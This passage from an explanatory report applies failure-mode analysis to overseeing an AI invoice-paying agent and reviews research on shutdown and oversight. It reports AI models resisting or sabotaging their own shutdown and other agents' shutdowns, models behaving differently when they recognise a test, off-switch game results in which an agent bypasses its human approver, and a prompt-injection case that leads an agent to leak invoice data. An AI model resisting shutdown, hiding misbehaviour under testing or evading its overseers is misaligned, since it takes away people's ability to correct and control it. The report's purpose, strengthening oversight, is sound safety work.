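| Fuzzy, two rules | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5= | 1 | 5= |
| Multi-criteria, every score must be bad | 1 | 3= | 2 | 3= | 5= | 5= |
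| Multi-criteria, one bad score is enough | 3= | 2 | 3= | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The unread approvals never rank below third, so the company can start work on them without settling which method is best. A formula isn't enough for the failed stop, because managers have to decide how much to spend on preventing a rare disaster, and somebody has to find out how likely an agent is to resist being stopped.

It would be sensible to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 individually, whatever its other scores, and to use expected loss with ranges for the rest. The team should keep all three scores on the worksheet, since they show why each failure is listed. However, most of these rankings start from the same 18 scores, and a second team might have scored the failures differently.

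## Studies of the method: do teams find the same failures and give the same scores?

The simplest way to test how much an FMEA depends on the team is to have two teams analyse the same process. Shebl, Franklin and Barber did this in 2009 with groups from two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). Both groups analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers invited 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory staff and managers, and 14 took part.

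### Two teams, two lists

Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, sets out how far apart the two worksheets were.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The teams did not agree on the five most serious failures either.

Multiplying the scores exaggerates the gap between the teams' totals. Each team listed about 50 failures, so the average RPNs are roughly 23 and 90. A failure that scores 3 on every scale has an RPN of 27, and one that scores 4.5 has an RPN of 91, so the second team's scores may have been only about a point and a half higher. Even so, a company that acts on every RPN of 100 or more would have far more to do if it used the second team's worksheet.

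The small overlap between the lists is more worrying, since nobody can score a failure that isn't on the worksheet. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing some and checking what share of the next catch is marked. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If it found 34 per cent of all failures, its 50 failures would be 34 per cent of about 147. The two lists contain 83 different failures, so about 64 would be missing from both.

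This estimate could be too high or too low. Two teams may describe the same failure in different words, which makes the overlap look too small and the total too large. Teams also tend to find the same obvious failures and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the total too small.

### Checking the lists against reported incidents

Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' work with other evidence. A researcher followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks, watched nurses prepare the drugs and drew a flowchart of the process. The flowchart's main steps matched those of both teams. The researchers also sent the results to 56 people who had declined to join, and three consultants replied. One was satisfied, one questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales, and one named important omissions, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight.

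The trust's incident database contained 22 relevant incidents from a three-year period, and 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Both teams had therefore missed omitted doses, the most commonly reported type of failure.

An omitted dose is about the simplest failure a process can have, because a step doesn't happen. A grid like the one for the invoice agent might have helped, since the guide word "absent" would have prompted the teams to consider omissions, but the study didn't test guide words. Checking the worksheet against old records is a more certain remedy. The invoice team could go through the company's past payment disputes in a day or two and see whether each has a row.

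The scores didn't match the database either. The teams mostly gave these failures severity scores of 5 to 7, whereas the staff who reported incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. The teams expected most of the failures to recur within a month, while the staff expected most to recur about once a year.

Part of this gap may come from the database, since hospital staff don't report everything. The two groups also seem to have rated different things. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst effect a failure might have, while the reporters had seen its actual effect. With so few incidents, the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence against the scores. The absence of omitted doses from the teams' lists is much stronger evidence against the lists, because seven reports are enough to show that this failure happens.

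### How far scorers agree

Radiotherapy clinics have published more data on scoring. At a British centre that treats lung cancer, a facilitator sent 34 failure modes to each member of the team to score alone on a scale from 1 to 10. According to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021), the members' scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on 17 of the 34. The team then met, settled on final scores, removed two failure modes and added four.

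One result from that clinic is relevant to AI oversight. The failure with the second-highest RPN was someone overriding a failed check of the radiation dose. It scored 10 for detection because the clinic had no way to detect it. The invoice company has a similar weakness because a clerk can release a payment that the monitor has held.

People often disagree because they are thinking of different events. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026), physicists from several institutions scored the same treatment process three times. Their scores moved closer together after they rewrote the failure modes as concrete scenarios. For the invoice agent, "the stop fails" might become "the manager gives the stop command at 3:55 and the copy on the second server keeps paying". But the physicists did the rewriting in a meeting held to reach consensus, so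 some of them may have moved towards the majority. The RPN and the Action Priority table also picked out the same top failures, but both methods used the same scores, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the scores were right.

*Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* (2022) is more encouraging. It compared a group that had full training and discussion with one that had only abbreviated training, and only 5 per cent of the RPNs differed significantly between them. Everyone had used the technique for at least three years, which probably helped. The comparison covers only the scores, so it doesn't show whether the two groups would have listed the same failures. Also, if the groups are small, even a large difference may not be statistically significant.

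Averaging the scores hides some of the disagreement between raters. In *Real-time gated proton therapy* (2025), individual RPNs in one group of raters went as high as 320, while the highest average was 207. When the researchers combined the scores of medical physicists and radiation therapists, the highest average fell to 142.

Scores can also change when the team does. For *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Shebl, Franklin and colleagues interviewed 20 pharmacists and a nurse who had led medicines teams in a national hospital improvement programme. One thought the team had wasted a lot of time and that it was easy to get caught up in the score. Another, quoted in Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz*, warned that if the scorers change halfway through, "things change dramatically". If a company replaces half its FMEA team and then reports a lower RPN, the drop may therefore reflect the new members'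 optimism. For a similar reason, *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* (2026) advises against comparing RPNs from groups that worked separately.

### FMEA and STPA on the same systems

If two FMEA teams miss different failures, a team might do better with another method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared FMEA with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven students used all three methods, each on a different system (a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). For each method, they had two hours of training and two hours to write software safety requirements, such as "the door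 must not open while the train is moving".

| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 0.30 | 88 |

STPA did best, but much of its lead over FMEA may come from the extra time. The students found 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23 per cent longer, so they found only about 10 per cent more per minute.

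The first column also adds up to exactly 1, so either no two methods produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The column therefore can't show whether STPA found everything FMEA did and more, or mostly different things. If the lists were mostly different, a team would gain more by using both methods than by switching.

The comparison could also have favoured STPA, because the researchers sorted the requirements into types partly with a scheme by Nancy Leveson, who developed the method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and the results rest on only nine group reports. The study is reasonable evidence that beginners can get useful results from STPA quickly, but weak evidence about what experienced engineers would find.

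### A hazard in which no part has failed

STPA starts with the losses to be prevented. The analyst then maps who or what controls each part of the system, which commands they use, and what information comes back. For every command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why any of these might happen.

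Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. In one resulting scenario, staff detect a security incident but delay shutting the agent down because urgent work would stop. They believe closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown.

Something similar could happen at the invoice company. Suppose a criminal gang sends 300 forged invoices in the last week of the month. The monitor holds 290 of them, and the clerk reads and rejects every one. She tells her manager, who could stop the agent but doesn't want suppliers to go unpaid at the end of the month. The list of rejected forgeries looks like proof that the safeguards are working, so the manager asks the clerk to keep a close watch and lets the agent run, and it pays the other ten forgeries.

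No part has failed. The monitor has missed one forgery in 30, which is its normal rate, the clerk has done her job, and the stop command would have worked if anyone had used it. The problem is that the manager sees how many forgeries the monitor caught but not how many it missed. A higher count looks reassuring even though it probably means more got through. An STPA analyst would find this by asking what the manager needs to know to give the stop command in time. The fix might be to require the agent to stop after three forgeries in a day and to authorize the clerk to stop it herself.

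FMEA can also find this hazard. The invoice team's grid lists "Manager waits for proof" under a late trigger. But a team could easily write "human error" in the cause column and stop there, whereas STPA requires it to examine the manager's information, aims and authority. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The demonstration didn't include an FMEA of the same system, so it doesn't show how much FMEA would have missed.

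The two methods also divide problems differently. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated filter approves a disguised harmful request while the human override is delayed. An FMEA would normally split this into two rows, but STPA can treat it as one scenario.

Mylius also describes a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a good result for so little work, although it is easier to recognise the importance of a defect after it has caused an incident.

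### Worksheets drafted by language models

A language model can fill in a worksheet in minutes. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) review the research on this in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. In one study, ChatGPT broke products such as electric scooters and car seats into their parts and listed how each part could fail, including some ways that human analysts had missed. The models also show promise at suggesting causes and effects, but their scores for severity, occurrence and detection were inconsistent. The review favours having the model draft the list and people do the ranking and checking.

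The studies in the review used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so current models may score more consistently. A team can test this by asking a model to score the same rows ten times, in a different order each time. A model could pass this test and still give wrong scores, as would a program that scored every row 5.

Programs trained on past worksheets have the same limitation. Younus and colleagues describe one project that used 1,532 recorded failures to predict risk ratings, with precision and recall of about 87 to 93 per cent. These figures measure how well the program reproduced the ratings in its records. It would presumably give lower scores if trained on the first hospital team's worksheet than if trained on the second team's.

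A model's draft is still useful for finding failures, as one more list to compare with the team's own. It would be unwise to get that draft from the model that runs the invoice agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025) warn that similar models can share weaknesses, so a forgery that deceives the agent may be missing from the draft too. Asking the same model twice also doesn't provide two independent opinions.

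### Scoring alone and recording disagreement

Hardly any of this evidence concerns AI oversight, apart from the work on AI agents by Mylius and by Reid and colleagues. It comes mainly from hospitals and students, so it doesn't show how much two teams would differ when analysing a stop command. AI teams might well do worse, because clinicians have years of experience with their treatments and few people have had to stop an agent in an emergency. The studies also don't compare organisations that use FMEA with similar ones that don't, so they can't establish whether the method prevents accidents. But they are good reason not to rely on a single team's list of failures or scores, and the precautions take little effort.

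Running two complete teams would be the most thorough precaution, but it would take a lot of time. Westgard cites an average of eight people and eight 90-minute meetings for a hospital FMEA, or 96 person-hours. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), staff at a children's hospital proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the others for lack of time.

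A smaller company can get much of the benefit by having each member list failures alone before the first meeting. The overlap between the lists then gives a rough idea of how many failures are still missing. After merging the lists, the members write each failure as a concrete scenario, score it alone, and record their scores before any discussion. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), two physicists scored independently, but the team discussed their differences until it agreed and kept no formal record of those differences, so a later reader can't tell which scores were disputed.

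Suppose five people at the invoice company score the failure "the stop command reaches no copy of the agent". These scores are invented.

| Scorer | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |
| Manager | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| IT engineer | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Auditor | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Security specialist | 10 | 7 | 9 | 630 |

The median scores are 10, 2 and 3, which give an RPN of 60, while the averages give 129. Neither is much use, because the security specialist scored a thief who blocks the command and the others scored a network fault. A meeting that went straight to consensus would probably have settled near 60 and hidden this disagreement, which is the most important information in the table. It is another reason to split this row by cause and score each part again.

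More formal methods show in their results how much the experts disagreed. In *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020), each expert ranks the failures separately for severity, occurrence and detection. Experts can leave out failures they know nothing about and add two imaginary ones to mark the ends of the scale, one with none of the quality being ranked and one with the most imaginable. A statistical model then places the failures along the scale. The more the experts agree that one failure ranks above another, the farther apart the model places them. Each position has a margin of uncertainty. The experts don't need to meet, but the method can't correct a mistake they all share.

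Touzet and colleagues recommend diverse panels and training in calibration. When a well-calibrated expert gives many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration training needs questions with known answers, which are easier to find for network faults than for agents that resist being stopped. Reid and colleagues advise checking judgements against several kinds of evidence, including simulations, operating data and deliberate attacks on the system.

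After the split, the five scorers might rate the occurrence of the network fault 2 or 3, which is close enough to use. For deliberate blocking, their ratings might run from 2 to 8. Further discussion is unlikely to narrow that range much, because none of the five has ever seen an agent or a thief block a stop command. The team should record the range on the worksheet and not replace it with a 5. The Action Priority is high even at the bottom of the range, so the company can start adding a second way to stop the agent before the scorers agree on a number.

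## Experiments on whether AI systems stop and whether people intervene

The five people who scored the failed stop disagreed most about deliberate blocking. Researchers have produced it in experiments by telling AI systems that they are about to be shut down, and have counted how often the systems interfere. Other researchers have put people in the clerk's position and counted the harmful actions they let through. Both kinds of experiment give a failure rate that the team can convert into an occurrence score.

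The precision of that rate depends on the number of trials. If an agent obeys the stop command in all of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because at that rate about one in 20 such series would contain no failure. In general, n trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n. On the company's scale, 3 per cent falls between scores of 3 and 4. The team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to justify a score of 1, which means less than one failure in 1,000.

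### The 2025 shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported the best-known shutdown tests in September 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

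Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but Grok 4 needed much stronger wording.

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted | Occurrence score |
|---|---|---|
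| Nothing about complying | 88 to 95% (range for the three models) | 10 |
| Comply with shutdown | 72% | 9 |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | 67% | 9 |
| Shutdown has priority over every other instruction | 2% | 3 |

If severity is 10 and detection is 9, the risk priority number (RPN) for an agent blocking its own shutdown could range from 270 to 900 for the same model doing the same task.

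BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, published a replication of Palisade's experiment that one participant completed in a week. It tested one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which was instructed to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished. The model interfered in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs in Palisade's report. The 95 per cent interval for the smaller trial is 8 to 22 per cent, so the difference could just about be due to chance. Both rates would give an occurrence score of about 6. The replication used Palisade's own code, so it is good evidence that the result is repeatable, but it would also have repeated any flaw in the design.

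### Were the instructions unclear?

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models may have been confused. The models were told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and may have concluded that finishing came first. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting when the DeepMind team told them exactly how to comply, and also when it told them that the shutdown would erase them to make way for a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after the second message, unless it realised that the message was part of a test.

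In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the DeepMind researchers leave self-preservation open as a motive but argue that the test isn't compelling evidence for it, because its results have too many other possible explanations. The BlueDot participant also tried the clarified wording on o4-mini and saw no interference in 100 runs. By the 3/n rule, that is still compatible with a true interference rate of up to 3 per cent.

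Confusion may not fully explain the resistance, because Grok 4 still resisted in two thirds of runs after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over the task. The motive also matters less to an FMEA team than to people debating whether AI systems want to survive. If the invoice agent keeps paying because it misunderstood the order, the stop has still failed. The team would enter "ambiguous order" as a cause, and it would be easy to fix. Real orders may not be as clear as DeepMind's. For example, a manager who has just discovered a fraud at 3:50 might type "hold everything until I'm back".

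Thorstad also objects that the task involved no significant harm, that it was only one task, and that most of the resistance to shutdown came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. He thinks the tests fall far short of supporting the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. The invoice company's question is much more modest, and a dull clerical task is a reasonable way to test it. But his point about Grok 4 matters to the company too. Models differ so much that the team should use results for the model it runs and ignore averages across models.

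### Interference with another agent's shutdown

A study from September 2026 tested whether one AI agent would interfere with the shutdown of another. According to Financial Express, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested 17 models and found interference in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, against 8.4 per cent of control runs. Another group, at two University of California campuses, had reported similar behaviour in the spring (Fortune, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

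The September study avoids one weakness of the 2025 tests. Its agents had no task to finish before the shutdown, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). The researchers had asked them only to explore their environment, so trying to complete a task can't explain the interference.

But the rate again depended heavily on the conditions. It rose when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked more final, and fell when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced the rate considerably, and an explicit ban on interfering reduced it without eliminating it. Giving the agents a task unrelated to the shutdown stopped the interference almost completely.

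The invoice agent works on an unrelated task, and monthly tests make its shutdown fairly routine, which suggests that 38.3 per cent is much too high for this company. However, the rate could be higher at the end of the month, when four copies run, or after a suspected fraud, when a stop might look more final than a test. Financial Express cautions that the study used controlled environments and doesn't show that present systems would resist a shutdown in the real world. Stops do fail in practice for various reasons, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counts 42 incidents out of 695 in which an attempt to intervene or hand over to a person did not restore human control.

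The result is most useful to a company that lets one AI agent shut down another. The invoice company could avoid the problem by having an ordinary program with no AI model in it deliver the stop command and cancel the bank login.

### Why one score is not enough

An occurrence score treats the failure rate as a property of the system, like the failure rate of a valve. In these experiments the rate depends on the wording too. If w is the share of real stop orders with a particular wording and r is the failure rate for that wording, then the overall rate is:

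w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose the company's model behaves like Grok 4, with a failure rate of 2 per cent when the order has absolute priority and 72 per cent when it is a plain request to comply. If one order in ten is a plain request, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.72, or 9 per cent. If half the orders are plain requests, it is 37 per cent. The occurrence score would then rise from 5 to 7 even though the model had not changed. A laboratory can measure the two failure rates but not the share of orders that are plain requests, because that depends on how the company's managers behave in an emergency.

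The team should therefore score each condition on its own row or, preferably, remove the variation. If a stop button always sends the same tested wording, the team has only one rate to estimate. Cancelling the agent's credentials is better still because it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction.

Evaluation awareness, meaning a system's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to remove. In one OpenAI training run reported in September 2025, the measured rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. A company therefore can't assume that results for an early version of a model will hold for a later one, even if the test hasn't changed.

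The effect on a score depends on how often the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises a share q of them and always complies when it does. If its true failure rate is r, the researchers will measure:

(1 − q) × r

If q is 20.6 per cent, a measured rate of 2 per cent means a true rate of about 2.5 per cent, which wouldn't change the score. If q is 95 per cent, the same measurement means a true rate of 40 per cent. Researchers usually detect test awareness from a model's written reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. The formula can't correct a measured rate of zero, because a model that always complies and one that recognises every test produce the same result.

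Awareness could also raise the measured rate. A model that mistakes a shutdown test for a puzzle might treat the shutdown as an obstacle it is supposed to get around, but comply with a real order. So the team can't assume the laboratory figure is a lower limit.

### The off-switch game

Researchers also use mathematical models to work out whether an agent would have a reason to accept shutdown. A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, shows that under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, and one that expects to do better by being off will press the button itself. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the problem reject this assumption.

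*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) offers a more hopeful model, in which the agent knows that its own estimate of what people want may be wrong. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Suppose the invoice agent believes that a payment has a 90 per cent chance of being worth $100 to the company and a 10 per cent chance of costing it $500. If the clerk never makes a mistake, the expected values are:

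- act: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40
- wait: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- switch off: 0

Waiting is best because the clerk approves the good payment and rejects the bad one. Waiting is also best in any other case where the agent believes the person is perfectly rational and sees any chance that its action would do harm.

The advantage can disappear if the person makes mistakes and the agent is confident. Suppose the chance of a loss is only one in 1,000, and the clerk approves a third of bad payments and rejects one good payment in 100. Acting is then worth $99.40 and waiting about $98.70, so the agent does better by not asking her.

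Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate exactly where this change happens when the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve. The agent waits only if:

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Here μ is the value the agent expects from acting, σ is its uncertainty about that value, and β measures how erratic the person's decisions are. If μ = 40, σ = 20 and β = 4, the limit is 50 and the agent waits. If better information halves its uncertainty to 10, the limit falls to 12.5 and the agent acts without approval. Such an agent therefore has less reason to defer as its confidence grows or its overseer becomes less reliable. Unread approvals would then be a failure of override and would also give the agent a reason to bypass the clerk.

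Real agents probably don't calculate like this, and the model has other limits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the usual assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic and gives a more general solution. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work in which even an agent with the right goals may resist because it has information the person lacks.

Programming errors are a more basic problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a game in which a faulty system causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the maximum gain of 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the same error may lead the system to ignore the person using the switch.

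### When each agent would wait but the group would not

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that individually accept correction will still accept it when they act together. They will if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the separate values, but they may not otherwise.

Suppose the company adds a purchasing agent, which places an order while the invoice agent pays the deposit. Each agent expects its own action to be worth 40 with an uncertainty of 20, and β is 4, so each would wait for approval if the other were switched off. But the supplier gives a discount worth 30 if both actions happen today. If the invoice agent expects the purchasing agent to place the order, the payment is worth 40 + 30 = 70, which is above the limit of 50, so it pays without waiting. The same calculation applies to the purchasing agent, which orders without waiting if it expects the invoice agent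 to pay.

The team would find nothing wrong if it safety-tested either agent alone, so it needs a worksheet row for the pair and a test that runs both together.

This result doesn't explain the interference in the September 2026 study, where agents acted to prevent another agent's shutdown, because each agent in the game decides only whether to wait for approval of its own action. The two results are separate reasons to test agents in groups.

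### People approving an agent's actions

The clerk's part in override is easier to study because researchers can watch people do similar work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Boredom can undermine self-control, for example when someone oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles and almost nothing happens. They also describe automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself. The evidence they review is mixed and includes cases in which people caught a system's errors.

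Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to mode 3, the unread approvals, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to put the raw invoice data in a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

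Each participant used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
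| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The last screen did not help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

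The extra reading is manageable for the invoice company. Its clerk sees about 40 held payments a day, which would take her 11 minutes to review with the first screen and 22 with the last. If she behaved like the volunteers, she would also refuse about two more genuine payments a day with the last screen.

Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is the main difference from the clerk's real job. She sees more than 800 false alarms for every forgery, so she has much less reason to expect one. The volunteers also made only 12 decisions, too few to get bored.

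### Confidence and loss of attention

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a longer task in which the danger was rarer. They gave 36 people six programming jobs each with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the available checks. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. Of 71 such defects with a usable outcome, people missed 43 (61 per cent). In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

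So the company can't tell how well the clerk is checking by asking how sure she is. Time spent on the task was a better sign. People averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Programming skill helped people catch the defect, but experience with AI agents didn't.

Two other jobs contained an obvious defect that made the checks fail. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct job came in between. The drop is large, but the second figure comes from only six people, so the result is fragile. If it holds up, a fraud warning might make the clerk more careful for a few payments but have little effect by the end of the morning.

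A better display can help people find an AI agent's errors faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people and agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. The researchers then designed a new display and compared it with the old one using Hedges' g, the difference between averages in standard deviations. With the new display, people took less time to find errors (−0.65) but were not meaningfully more accurate (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These figures are rough because the comparison included only 12 people.

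Hossain and colleagues saw fewer unsafe approvals as their screens improved, so the two studies disagree somewhat, possibly because their best screen compared the action with a stated rule, whereas the web tasks often had no fixed definition of a correct answer. An invoice is closer to the first case, because the clerk can compare it with an order.

Imperfect supervision can still be worthwhile. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. Human supervision helped the agents avoid the tricks, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental load increased.

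Reading everything more carefully is also difficult. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating, though the study has no error rates. A clerk with a long queue of held payments might well react the same way.

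### A range for the unread approvals

The invoice team gave mode 3 an occurrence score of 7 because it guessed that the clerk approves a third of the forgeries the monitor holds. The experiments suggest a range. The results below assume a severity of 7, a detection score of 6 and about 11.6 held forgeries a year.

| Experimental condition | Share let through | Occurrence | RPN | Forgeries paid a year |
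|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 24% | 6 | 252 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55% | 8 | 336 | 6.4 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, all hidden defects | 61% | 8 | 336 | 7.0 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, after an obvious defect and then a correct job | 91% | 10 | 420 | 10.5 |

The programmers' results are still relevant to the clerk's task, even though the programmers had no warning about the hidden defects and the monitor flags each payment it holds. Flags would normally make the task easier, but these are almost always wrong, so they give the clerk little warning.

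A range of 6 to 9 seems reasonable. The 11 tasks behind the last row are enough to raise the upper end above 8, but too few to justify a 10. This gives an RPN of 252 to 378. At the bottom of that range, the unread approvals rank just below the missed forgeries, which have an RPN of 256. The Action Priority is high across the whole range, so the uncertainty is no reason to delay a better screen.

The company could narrow the range by planting test forgeries among the held payments and counting how many the clerk approves. About 90 would be enough to estimate her approval rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Over a year, that is nearly two a week, compared with one real forgery a month, and the tests might make her more careful. In the programming experiment, people caught 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results,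 though practice may also have helped. The measured rate would therefore apply to a clerk who knows she is being checked, and it would stay valid only if the company kept planting forgeries.

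## Tests of monitors: misses, false alarms and delay

The company can also plant forgeries among its incoming invoices and count how many the monitor misses. AI laboratories test the monitors of their own agents in much the same way. Four measures describe how well a monitor works:

- coverage: the share of harmful actions that the monitor gets to check
- miss rate: the share of those that it passes as harmless
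- false alarm rate: the share of harmless actions that it flags
- delay: the time between an action and the moment an alarm reaches someone able to act

If c is coverage, m the miss rate and t the share of alarms that arrive in time, the share of harmful actions that people have a chance to stop is:

c × (1 − m) × t

Suppose 2 per cent of forgeries bypass the invoice monitor, it misses one in 30 of those it checks, and 5 per cent of its alarms arrive after four o'clock. The clerk then gets an alarm in time for 0.98 × 0.967 × 0.95, or 90 per cent, of forgeries. The other 10 per cent get through before the clerk decides anything, three times as many as the miss rate alone suggests.

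In the worksheet rows for the monitor's own failures, the miss rate determines the occurrence score for missed forgeries (mode 4), and the false alarm rate determines it for held payments (mode 5). In other rows the monitor is a means of detection. If it also watched the bank's queue after a stop, its coverage, miss rate and delay would determine the detection score for queued payments (mode 2). Catching 90 per cent of them in time would justify a score of about 3, but if every alarm came the next morning, the score would be 10.

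### Why nearly all alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94 per cent) are real. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

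| Miss rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 0.99% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Eliminating misses makes almost no difference to the share of real alarms, while a lower false alarm rate makes a large one.

The invoice company has a similar ratio, with about 12 forgeries in 100,000 payments a year. If its monitor flagged 1 per cent of genuine payments instead of 10 per cent, the clerk would see four held payments a day instead of 40. She could then spend more than five minutes on each in the time she now needs for all 40.

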